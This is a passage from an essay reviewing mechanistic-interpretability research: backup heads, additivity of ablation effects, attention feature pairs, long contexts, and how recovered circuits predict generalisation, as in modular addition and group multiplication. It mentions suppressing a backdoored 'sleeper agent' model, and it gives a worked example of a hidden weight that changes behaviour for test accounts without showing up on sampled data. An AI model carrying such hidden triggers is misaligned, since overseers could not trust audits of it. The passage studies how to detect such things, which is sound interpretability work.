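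The team also proved that no measurement of single components in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method measures each head's effect before and after removing a known group, and looks for heads whose effect grows. This takes far fewer runs than testing every combination, and it ranked the documented backups well above most other heads. But the researcher must already know which group to remove. In twelve further tests covering four types of mechanism, the method's scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven, though the average correlation was only 0.12.

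Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what is called "repair" has a simpler explanation than one component detecting damage to another and responding. Suppose component A adds 5 to the score, and component B reads A's output and adds −0.4 times as much, or −2. The score is 3. Without A, B also adds nothing, so removing A lowers the score by 3, not 5. Removing B alone raises the score by 2, and removing both lowers it by 3. The interaction is the drop from removing both minus the drops from removing each alone, or 3 − 3 − (−2) = 2, although every step is linear and nothing has switched on. A researcher who knew the connection from A to B could have worked all this out from a single normal run, but separate descriptions of A and B would not have been enough.

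Ahmad and colleagues tested this account on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The team turned these neurons' signal down in steps, from its normal value to the value for the opposite verdict, and fitted a straight line to the response of each later component:

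contribution = own + γ × signal

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal, and γ is the strength of the coupling. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights, with a negative γ. Lines fitted at three signal levels predicted the responses at levels in between, with a typical error of 9 per cent of the component's range. The weights alone also roughly predicted which couplings would be strongest. This is one of the better arguments for compositional analysis, because the coupling explains a response that would look unpredictable in a list of single effects. However, the team studied only one task, one answer token, and components whose output vectors pointed to words about truth or falsity.

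Counterweights are probably only part of the explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment on Pythia-410M, a small open model, in which the first ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, were removed one at a time. Heads that suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it, as expected of counterweights, while backup heads contributed more. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads didn't reproduce the backups' response, so they must also react through some indirect route.

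Later layers also counteract earlier ones in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they scaled up one layer's output, the next layer counteracted it more strongly. The reversal was selective, cancelling some directions almost completely and strengthening others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that layers write several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit. At the last part of the number 1,808,202, for instance, one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". If so, an accurate list of the features at one layer would include some that the next layer was about to remove.

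A behaviour can survive the removal of its main components without self-repair. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studies induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. Ablating the five strongest removed between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of the benefit, depending on the model. Other heads may have taken over, but they may equally have been contributing separately all along.

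### Who did what to whom

A list of a network's active features can leave out how those features relate to one another. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a scene with a duck and a capybara. If a network represents the scene by adding a duck vector to a capybara vector, then a duck sitting on a capybara has the same representation as a capybara sitting on a duck.

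A network can avoid this by transforming each vector according to its role before adding them:

r = Ax + By

Here x is the animal on top, y is the animal underneath, and A and B are different matrices. For example, duck could be (1, 0) and capybara (0, 1), with A copying its input into the first two of four places and B copying its input into the last two. A duck on top of a capybara then gives (1, 0, 0, 1), and a capybara on top of a duck gives (0, 1, 1, 0).

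A sparse autoencoder trained on such vectors would probably find two duck features, one for each role, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. A researcher who labelled both of them "duck" would get the same list, duck and capybara, for both scenes. Labels that included the role would fix that, but 10,000 concepts in five roles would need 50,000 entries. Someone who had worked out the matrices could calculate every echo from the original 10,000 vectors, including those for combinations that appeared in no example.

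Echo features could also make a model harder to steer, because the best direction for predicting behaviour may not be the best one for controlling it. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's features to the current token. Toxic content then has two directions, v for the current token and Av for the previous one. A classifier could detect toxicity from Av alone, but if the model relied mostly on v when choosing the next word, removing Av would have little effect on its output.

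Networks might also bind concepts by reference. Given "the duck is in the red box and the capybara is in the blue box", a model could attach one arbitrary tag to both "duck" and "red box", and a different tag to both "capybara" and "blue box". Neither tag would mean anything by itself, so a search for features with recognisable meanings would miss them. Links of this kind between token positions become more important in long contexts. Wattenberg and Viégas present all these mechanisms as possibilities and leave open how much real networks use them.

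### Activations and the model's own features

Sparse autoencoders and similar methods usually learn features from the activations of a single layer, but activations alone do not show which structure the model uses. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder can describe each object with two active features, such as "blue" and "square", or with one, "blue square". Training favours using few active features, so the autoencoder will tend to learn the combined version. The activations would be the same if the later layers did use the combinations.

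If the examples contain no red circles, the autoencoder will learn three combined features, none of which fits a red circle. A model that processes colour separately will still treat a red circle as red, but one that relies on the combinations may not. To predict what a model will do, a researcher has to look at how its later layers use the activations.

Activations can also contain structure that the model doesn't use. For example, ten neurons might together approximate x², while the next layer uses only the weighted sum that gives the answer. The other nine directions in activation space would be by-products, but some could look meaningful to a researcher who studied the activations alone. Patterns in the data cause the same problem. If two input variables always lie on a particular curve, their activations will trace a curve too, even if the model doesn't use the relationship between them.

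*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) shows that this problem arises in practice with language models. Each prompt in its experiment contains three variable elements, A, B and C. Standard statistics can split the final token's activation into a part due to each element and a part due to each combination. All the combination parts were highly organised, so their structure alone could not show which ones the model needed. Subtracting the part for B and C, or the part for C and A, barely changed the model's accuracy, but subtracting the part for A and B, or for all three, changed it drastically at certain layers.

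Defenders of feature dictionaries reply that a researcher can change a feature and see whether the output responds, which rules out many by-products. They also argue that combined features may be good enough for people. Someone who wants to know what redness does can add up the effects of "red square" and "red circle", and a catalogue of a model's concepts would be very valuable even if the model divided them up differently. Proponents of the objection accept that it is not conclusive, but they point out that a researcher who uses later layers to correct a dictionary is no longer studying activations in isolation. They add that transcoders take some account of the model's computation but can still learn combined features where the model keeps colour and shape separate.

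I think the objection holds for dictionaries built from one layer's activations and never checked against the rest of the model. It applies less to the neuron descriptions of Tigges and colleagues, who traced what drove each neuron and what used its output.

### Do interpretable pieces make an interpretable whole?

A more general argument is that understanding every piece of a system and how the pieces connect isn't enough to understand the whole. A person can know how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor, how to write software for that processor and how to train a neural network with it, and still not know how the trained network produces its answers. On this view, if ten thousand researchers each interpreted a small circuit, the main problem of how to combine their findings would remain unsolved.

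The usual reply is that people build things they understand out of parts they understand, such as chip factories and operating systems with tens of millions of lines of code. Understanding the parts also helps people form the abstractions needed to understand the whole. Critics answer that our understanding of even these systems is incomplete, but the examples still show that the transistor argument proves only that understanding can be lost. Much depends on how the parts interact. Engineers try to make sure that one part of a system affects another only in a few documented ways. Training does not enforce this, and superposition may even add interference weights, which are connections that serve no purpose. A trained network could still be nearly additive, and some evidence suggests that many are.

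### How well does addition predict?

The most direct check is to measure the interactions within many pairs of components. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) did this for 184 pairs of important neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs in Qwen3-4B. The interactions were noisy, and their sum for each prompt correlated only weakly (about 0.2) with the error left by single effects. That supports an additive ranking as a first approximation. However, the pairs came from the neurons with the largest individual importance, which would exclude dormant backups.

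*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) compares attention heads with selected MLP neurons in medical language models. The interactions were at most 0.36 in every model except AlphaMed-8B, where the joint effect was 1.8 smaller than the sum of the single effects, which was about 7.6. The paper interprets this shortfall as redundancy, but a shortfall would also appear if both components were needed (an AND), and components that purely back each other up would make the joint effect larger than the sum. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) found non-negligible interactions in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but used only three examples.

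Whether interactions are worth modelling also depends on the task. *ProxySPEX* (2025) estimates interactions explicitly. On history questions, it chose better sets of attention heads to keep in Llama-3.1-8B than an additive method did, and interactions grew stronger in the deeper layers. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for five heads whose removal would most damage the same model family's performance in mathematics. An additive method did about as well as ProxySPEX on this task, while using fewer runs and searching the whole model. However, ProxySPEX was given only a tenth of its usual number of runs. A few important heads may be easy to find without modelling interactions, but choosing a set of heads that can work together without the rest is harder.

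The strongest evidence for addition comes from Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They took ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 filters, removed a random 5 per cent of the filters and recorded how far the right answer was ahead of its closest rival. They did this 100,000 times for each image and fitted a linear regression:

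predicted margin = b + sum of w_i over the filters that remain

The formula gives each filter i one score, w_i, and has no terms for interactions between filters. On new random sets of removed filters, the correlation between predicted and actual margins averaged 0.65. Scores from removing one filter at a time reached only 0.34. The method also worked on other image classifiers and on two language models.

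A correlation of 0.65 means that the additive scores explain roughly 42 per cent of the variation (0.65² ≈ 0.42). The rest could be due to interactions or to errors in estimating so many scores, and the correlation doesn't separate the two. The scores also reflect some interactions, because the regression measures each filter's average effect while others are missing. Suppose that each of the two backups from the table is missing 5 per cent of the time. Removing one causes a loss of 5 only when the other is also missing, so each gets a score of 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. The formula then predicts a loss of 0.5 when both are removed, which is better than predicting zero but still far below the true loss of 5.

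A close fit would not rule out strong interactions either. With the same random removals, an additive formula explains about 97 per cent of the variation for the AND in the table, even though its components depend on each other completely. Both components are missing at once in only one run in 400, so the formula is almost never tested on the case it gets wrong. Shah and colleagues show that one can often ignore interactions when removing components at random. Their result is much weaker evidence about what happens when someone removes all the backups for one behaviour, or when an unusual input silences several related components together.

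Additive scores have still been useful for changing how models behave on new data. Shah and colleagues used them to choose eight filters whose removal cut ResNet-50's accuracy on chain-link fences from 66 to 20 per cent without lowering its overall accuracy. The edit had the same effect on sketches, which look quite unlike the photographs they had used. In another classifier, which relied on misleading cues in its training data, removing 210 filters raised accuracy on the group of images it had classified least accurately from 64 to 83 per cent. However, each set of scores applies to a single image, and the regression gives no rule for calculating another image's scores. The team had to compare scores across sample images to choose an edit, and they had to test it on sketches to find out whether it would work on them.

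## Why do long contexts make interactions harder to ignore?

An image classifier always takes a picture of the same size, but a language model's input can be ten words or an entire book. Earlier text can affect a neuron only through attention heads. How strongly a head connects two positions depends on what is at both, and the number of positions grows with the length of the text.

### Attention as pairs of features

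A head's score for two positions is the dot product of a query and a key, and both are linear functions of the residual stream if one again leaves layer normalisation aside. Once a sparse autoencoder has split the stream into features at each position, a researcher can multiply the product out. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the result, which in simplified notation is

score = (1/√d) · Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (q_i · k_j) + other terms

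Here a_i is the activation of feature i at the reading position, and b_j is the activation of feature j at the position the head reads from. The head's query matrix turns the direction of feature i into q_i, and its key matrix turns the direction of feature j into k_j. The other terms come from the head's constant biases and the part of the stream that the autoencoder does not reconstruct.

Every term in the double sum is a product, so it is zero if either feature is absent, and each pair behaves like an AND. Computing the score requires q_i · k_j, which separate descriptions of the two features would not include.

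With 50 active features at each position, two positions have 50 × 50 = 2,500 feature pairs. An attention head at one position therefore has 2.5 million pairs when it attends over 1,000 tokens and 250 million over 100,000. Because the head attends from every position, its total grows with the square of the context length, from about 1.25 billion pairs to 12.5 trillion.

These totals overstate the problem. The pairs are not independent, because a head's queries and keys have few dimensions (64 in GPT-2 small). A few pairs may also account for most of a given score. But a researcher still has to find those pairs, which can differ between texts.

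### Competition between positions

The head converts its scores into weights with the softmax:

weight on position t = exp(s_t) / Σ_u exp(s_u)

The sum in the denominator runs over every position the head can read from, so each weight depends on all the scores. Suppose one relevant position has a score of 5 and every other position has a score of 0.

| Tokens in context | Feature pairs | Weight on the relevant position | Score it would need for half the weight |
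|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25,000 | 94% | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 million | 13% | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 250 million | 0.15% | 11.5 |

The features at the relevant position are the same in each row, and so are those at the reading position. Only the amount of irrelevant text has changed. Someone who had studied the head on ten-token prompts would expect it to fetch the relevant information almost perfectly, and would be badly wrong about a book. (Trained models can partly avoid this by giving irrelevant positions very low scores.)

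Competition also lets a head follow an order of priority. If one kind of token, A, scores 8 and another, B, scores 4, then B gets less than 2 per cent of the weight when both are present and nearly all of it when A is missing. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *HeadVis* and want to know how often heads work this way. They had examined one pair of positions at a time, which can't reveal such a rule.

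### How earlier text changes a head's role

Anthropic reported a clear case in November 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions correctly. When researchers put a sentence before each question suggesting that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about chance. "Harm detection" features on the key side had interacted with "refusal" features on the query side and lowered the attention scores of the correct answer. Turning down one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent. "Attends to the correct answer" would have been a good description of the heads involved on the plain questions, but it became unreliable once the extra sentence was added.

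Luger and colleagues built a tool for viewing an attention head's behaviour across many texts and found that narrow tasks often give a misleading idea of what a head does. Earlier work had identified one head by its part in choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most strongly were such questions. The head seems to help the model repeat earlier content by picking out the content it is about to output, and it uses different features to do this in a quiz, a sentiment-classification task and a dialogue. The team's best guess is that these are all the same function, but they do not have a description precise enough to test.

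Another head tends to attend to the odd one out. In 98 per cent of 185 test sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, four correctly and one wrongly, the head attended from the country's token more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The pattern was less clear in real text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight dropped to 0.08. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian non-profit mentioned earlier, and had written Zambian features at the position of "a", so the later head's attention could not have been predicted from the word itself.

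Many published feature descriptions are based on text too short to show long-range effects. For one set of attention features in GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia, a website where researchers share features and their explanations, draws its examples from 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each. None of these prompts is long enough to show an influence from 500 tokens back.

Longer snippets would help with that, but not with in-context learning, where a mapping may exist in only one prompt. If a user writes that "blick" means red and asks for a blick scarf many pages later, no description written beforehand contains the link between "blick" and red.

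Models often combine components to look up such a link. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) found that induction heads can explain in-context learning in small models that consist only of attention layers, and that these heads form only in models with at least two such layers. One head marks each token with information about the token before it, and a later head uses those marks to find what followed the current token last time. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) found two types of circuit for in-context learning in very small models. Which type prevailed depended partly on how varied the training data were.

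### Tracing why a head attends where it does

Until 2025, Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace an answer back through a model's features, treated attention patterns as fixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph showed that the model had copied the name from the earlier "Sally", but not why it had picked that word over any other.

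Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features and listing the pairs by size. They also calculated how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph. In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that mattered attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The team then removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the input used to compute these heads' attention scores. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted typical names for aunts.

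Feature pairs were essential to explaining how the model judged whether a banana is yellow. It answered "Yes", and "No" when the question said red. In both cases the decisive signal came from fairly similar features on the word "banana", and those features didn't show why the answers differed. The answers differed because different attention heads carried the signal. A banana–yellow pair raised the scores of one group, called concordance heads, and lowered those of another, called discordance heads. A banana–red pair did the reverse. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the queries of these heads was enough to change "Yes" to "No".

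The same heads also helped to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The team had therefore found a way of checking claims that covers both fruit and arithmetic, which is encouraging for predicting behaviour on new inputs. Someone who knew only the features on "banana" would have had no reason to expect the connection.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. A list of feature pairs explains an attention score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores at other positions, and the team still had to look for important competitors by hand. They could not fully trace how the model recognised the right option in a multiple-choice question, because the autoencoders' errors hid the inputs from other positions. They had to alter between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads to stop the model repeating "Sally", probably because other heads compensated. When they held the remaining heads' attention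 patterns fixed, altering fewer than half as many heads was enough.

An explanation of one score may also fail to generalise. Luger and colleagues studied an early head that helps count the length of a line and also joins the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs in individual examples suggested that the head would join the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the team tested each year, they found that it attends strongly only up to 1986.

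Other researchers have tried to shorten the list of pairs. A LessWrong post, *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary*, made the case that separate dictionaries for queries and keys would reveal the concepts a head uses but not how they interact. nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, a post from November, describes replacing every layer of GPT-2 with transcoders, including a pair for queries and keys. One transcoder finds a few features at the reading position and the other finds a few at the position it reads from. They rebuild the scores of head h as

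query_h = constant + Σ_i a_i u_i,h

key_h = constant + Σ_j b_j v_j,h

score_h = query_h · key_h / 8

All the heads in a layer share the same features, but each head has its own vectors u and v. (The 8 is the square root of 64, the query length.) Between 10 and 20 features are active per token, so two positions have 100 to 400 pairs instead of 2,500. Over 1,000 tokens, one head at one reading position would have 100,000 to 400,000 pairs. These are much easier to search than 2.5 million, provided that the rebuilt attention pattern stays close to the original.

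One entry can also stand for many pairs. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space that queries and keys share into a few low-dimensional parts. They found parts for categories of meaning and for binding (which item belongs with which). A single part for categories could in principle cover fruit attending to fruit and tools attending to tools. Luger and colleagues suspect some heads will be hard to split this way, because their behaviour may need nearly all their dimensions.

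In *Feature-Resolved Attention*, Manning-Coe, Aljaafari and colleagues split attention by feature to steer models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. They completely suppressed one model's "sleeper agent" behaviour, a kind of backdoor. Neuronpedia now offers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model, in which sparse attention units replace the original attention layers. It also shows the main feature pairs that determine which position each unit attends to.

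In a long text, a researcher can work backwards along the strongest links instead of listing every pair. Luger and colleagues solved the puzzle of the Zambian "a" this way. They noticed the Zambian feature there, looked for the only related word earlier in the passage, and ranked all the heads by how strongly they connected the two. Researchers could automate this search by looking for the smallest set of earlier components without which the head would not have attended to that position. If the three strongest links at each step were enough, going back five steps would mean examining 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 links, however long the text was.

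The demonstrations so far give little evidence of how well this works on long contexts. The Aunt Sally prompt is 12 words long, and Luger and colleagues note that heads which often attend over long distances have been studied less. The search also depends on a few strong links to follow, and a head that spreads its attention thinly over thousands of positions has none.

### When distant text has a simple effect

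Heads that spread their attention widely may be the easiest to summarise. Alex Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied six of the 12 heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small. All six attend broadly and depend only weakly on which tokens they read. First-layer heads have just a token and its position to work with, so Gibson could approximate each attention weight as

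weight on position i = p_i c_i / Σ_j p_j c_j

where p_i is the head's preference for the position and c_i its preference for the token there. The approximation typically moved about 5 per cent of the attention to the wrong positions.

For these six heads the denominator changes fairly little from one text to another. Gibson measured it once, on a "calibration text" with an ordinary share of common words such as "the" and "of", and then treated it as a constant. This removes the competition between positions. With the current token and position also held fixed, the combined contribution of the six heads to a neuron becomes a weighted sum over the surrounding text:

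input to the neuron ≈ Σ_i p_i · r(token i)

Now p_i is a position weight that the six heads share, and r, which Gibson calculated from the weights, gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. Each surrounding token adds its own amount, so nobody has to examine pairs of features.

Gibson used these numbers to find hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to the general character of a text. Neuron 704 separates British and other Commonwealth English from American English. "Colour", "Labour" and "BBC" push it one way, and "color", "center" and "mom" push it the other. The method can find neurons that were inactive on the calibration text, so it can reveal responses to kinds of text the researcher never showed the model.

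A longer context can improve the approximation. If the surrounding tokens were independent draws from one distribution, the variance of the denominator would be proportional to Σ p_i². For a head that attends equally to N positions, this sum is N × (1/N)² = 1/N. Going from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 would therefore make the typical fluctuation ten times smaller, even though the number of feature pairs would grow a hundredfold. Real documents are less uniform. Computer code contains unusually few common words, and it gave outlying denominators in two of the six heads.

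A short list of words describes neuron 704 well, so Gibson's result is good evidence against the claim that long contexts always make single components unintelligible. The result does not extend easily to the heads that Kamath and colleagues studied, because those heads pick out one name or one answer from everything else, which makes competition central to what they do, and because they read features that earlier layers have assembled from other positions. Gibson's method is also compositional, since it produced the list by working out how attention heads feed the neuron. Composition can evidently be simple enough to fit into a description of one component, at least in the first layer of a small model.

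### Long outputs

The circuits in these examples each explain one token, such as "Sally", "B" or "Yes". Much of what people want to predict unfolds over thousands of tokens, such as whether a model keeps following its instructions throughout a long programming task. Each token the model generates joins the context, and all later positions can read from it. Explaining a 2,000-token answer this way would take 2,000 circuits, plus an account of how the early ones affect the later ones.

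Small errors also accumulate. If each explanation predicted its token correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, the chance of getting all 2,000 right would be about 13.5 per cent (0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135). Many errors would be harmless, such as predicting "large" instead of "big", but wrongly predicting a "not" or a file name could change everything after it. Barez and colleagues warn that as models grow, they may reason in ways that researchers cannot yet trace.

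When a model writes out its reasoning, people can read some of what passes from one step to the next. But attention heads read the residual stream at earlier positions, which can hold much more information than the visible word, as it did at the "a" in the passage about Zambia.

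## Why should knowing the computation help predict behaviour on new inputs?

Following an attention head's choices back through pairs of features takes a lot of work. One reason to do it anyway is the hope that the result will hold for inputs nobody has examined. The argument behind this hope has four steps:

1. Many functions give the same outputs on the inputs a researcher has examined, and different outputs elsewhere.
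2. A description of when a component fires summarises the examined inputs, so it does not show which of those functions the network computes.
3. A rule for calculating the component from earlier features gives a value for every combination of those features, including combinations nobody has examined.
4. Someone who has the rule, and can say which earlier features a new input activates, can therefore predict the component's value on that input.

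Many different functions can fit the same data. If a component depends on n features, each either on or off, there are 2ⁿ combinations of features. After a researcher has examined k of these combinations, 2^(2ⁿ − k) on/off rules still fit everything observed. With ten features and 1,000 of the 1,024 combinations examined, 2²⁴ rules remain, or about 17 million. Training is more likely to produce some of these rules than others, so someone who knew which ones could discard many of the rest without looking inside the network.

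A label such as "fires for doctors" does have implications for inputs outside the sample, so the claim about descriptions is a little too strong. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons fired strongly on new text written to match their labels. But how a label extends to new inputs depends on the words someone chose for it, and the data may support other words equally well. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose the masculine Spanish article "el". In their toy training data every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, so "doctor" and "male" fit the neuron equally well. If the neuron detects doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias, whereas if it detects males, the model is only expressing a gender it was given. As with the fins and fingers in the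 fish photographs, more data of the same kind would not show which one the neuron detects, but examining what feeds into the neuron might, if the model has separate features for profession and gender.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers messages from customers. Feature A is active when the customer is angry, feature B when the message contains swearing, and a later feature C makes the model apologise. In the training data, angry customers always swear and nobody else does, so A and B always occur together. Three different rules for C fit these data perfectly:

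| Message | A | B | ReLU(A + B − 1) | ReLU(A) | ReLU(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and polite (in training) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Angry, with swearing (in training) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Angry but polite (new) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheerful, with swearing (new) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On the training data, the label "fires for angry messages with swearing" is accurate for C under all three rules. The weights differ between the rules, and so do the predictions for new messages.

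A researcher could also tell the rules apart by ablation, without any new messages. If they remove A while the model reads an angry message with swearing, C drops to zero under the first two rules in the table but stays at 1 under ReLU(B). Removing B instead distinguishes the first two, because C stays at 1 only under ReLU(A). Ablating an earlier feature in effect creates a combination of features that was missing from the training data.

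Knowing the training process can also help. A and B have the same value on every training input, so gradient descent changes their weights by equal amounts. If both weights start at 0.1 and there is no constant term, someone could work out from the training set-up alone that each weight will end at 0.5 and that C will be 0.5 on both kinds of new message.

Studying the weights is more useful when there are many features. With two features there are only four combinations, so it is easier to send an angry but polite message and see what happens. With 20 features there are about a million combinations, but a rule of this form still has only 20 weights and a constant.

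Now add a feature D, which is active when the message comes from a test account. No training message does, and D feeds into C with a weight of −2:

C = ReLU(A + B − 1 − 2D)

D is zero on every training input, so a researcher who traces C on those inputs will recover ReLU(A + B − 1). For an angry message with swearing from a test account, the recovered rule gives 1, but the network computes ReLU(1 + 1 − 1 − 2) = 0, and the model does not apologise.

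Such a weight could easily exist. The gradient for D's weight is proportional to D's activation, so training on data without D leaves the weight unchanged, apart from any weight decay. The model might have learned the −2 earlier in training. More often, D would have been common enough in training but missing from the researcher's much smaller sample. The researcher could find the connection by reading all the weights into C, but not by tracing activity on that sample.

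### What the argument assumes

The failure with D breaks one assumption, that the rule leaves out nothing important. A dormant backup head would break it too.

The argument also assumes that earlier features keep their meaning on new inputs. If A actually responds to exclamation marks, the prediction for a politely furious customer may be wrong even if the rule for C is exactly right. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a "refusal" feature identified on chat-formatted text failed to generalise to ordinary web text. Researchers can guard against this by working out how the network computes A, then how it computes A's inputs, and so on back to the tokens, but few go that far. They usually stop at some layer and rely on a description of what a feature responds to, so most compositional explanations depend on per-component ones.

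Finally, to use the rule to predict behaviour on a new input, someone has to know which features that input will activate. If they have to run the model to find out, they will also see its answer and won't need a prediction. The rule is more useful for whole classes of input. One can infer from the full formula for C, without running the model, that it will never apologise to a test account, however angry the message is.

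### Modular addition

The best-known case of a recovered computation explaining generalisation is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. For example, 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. Its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

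The same network had therefore fitted the same training pairs in two ways. Early in training it had memorised the answers, and later it used a method that works for every pair. This method turns each number a into an angle, w·a, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The network represents the angle by its sine and cosine, and combines two numbers using the identities that schoolchildren learn in trigonometry:

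cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The score for each possible answer c is then a weighted sum over several values of k:

score(c) = Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c))

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so every term peaks at the right answer. With only one value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as high. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 gets 99.8 per cent of the top score. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and the wrong answers that come closest differ for each. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 only about 1.4.

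The formula doesn't depend on which pairs were in the training set, which explains why the network does well on the others. Each number appeared in each position in about 34 training pairs, so the test pairs were new combinations of familiar parts, as in the argument above.

The evidence for the formula is strong. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric expressions, which raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the loss. Keeping only those frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output had mostly been noise.

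It is a weaker case of prediction because the team already knew that the network generalised when they explained why. They found that the general method developed between about the 1,400th and 9,400th passes, before test accuracy jumped, so in principle they could have used the internals to predict the jump. But they measured the method's development using the five frequencies of the finished network, and they had no general way to predict when a jump would come.

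*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same mathematics in a model that does the sums with images. But networks do not always use the same algorithm. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes how researchers named Nanda's version the "clock" and found an alternative, the "pizza", which can exist alongside other algorithms in one network. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms.

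### The dispute over group multiplication

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group, roughly a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to work out the result of one shuffle followed by another. They proposed that the networks use a general form of the method for modular addition, in which a network represents each shuffle as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the comparison gives the cosines above.

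Their evidence looked convincing. Two patterns that the theory predicts accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in one network's output scores, and removing the rest did not change the loss. Chughtai and colleagues also found that networks with different random starting weights used different sets of matrices. They concluded that studying one network is not enough to understand the others, even when all use the same general method.

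Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and came to a different conclusion. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial one-dimensional case. In their account, neurons perform simple tests, such as whether the combined shuffle takes card 1 to place 5. One of the two shuffles determines where card 1 goes first, and the other determines which place ends up as place 5. The neuron receives a number for each, and the two numbers cancel exactly when the places match. There are 25 such tests, one for each card and place, and together they identify any shuffle. (Mathematicians call the set of shuffles that pass one of these tests a coset.)

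Most of the evidence for matrix multiplication also fitted the coset account, so Stander and colleagues looked for predictions that would distinguish the two. A ReLU outputs zero when the numbers cancel, but also when their sum is negative, so a zero from one neuron is not reliable evidence that they cancel. If the coset account is right, replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should help, because the neuron would then output zero only when the numbers cancel. When the team made this change in trained networks, accuracy reached 100 per cent and the loss fell, which nobody would have expected from the matrix account.

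Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, later found structure that both teams had missed and used it to partly reconcile the two accounts. For 45 per cent of their networks, they also turned the new explanation into a proof that accuracy was at least 95 per cent.

This dispute complicates the case for compositional interpretability. All the accounts describe a network that combines shuffles correctly, so they make the same prediction for unseen pairs. Chughtai's and Stander's accounts could be clearly distinguished only by altering the network. A correct prediction on new inputs is weak support for an explanation if its rivals imply the same prediction, and a researcher can predict correctly from a mistaken explanation. The dispute arose even though the teams had tiny networks, a list of every possible input, and a task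 that mathematicians understand completely.

### A formal version

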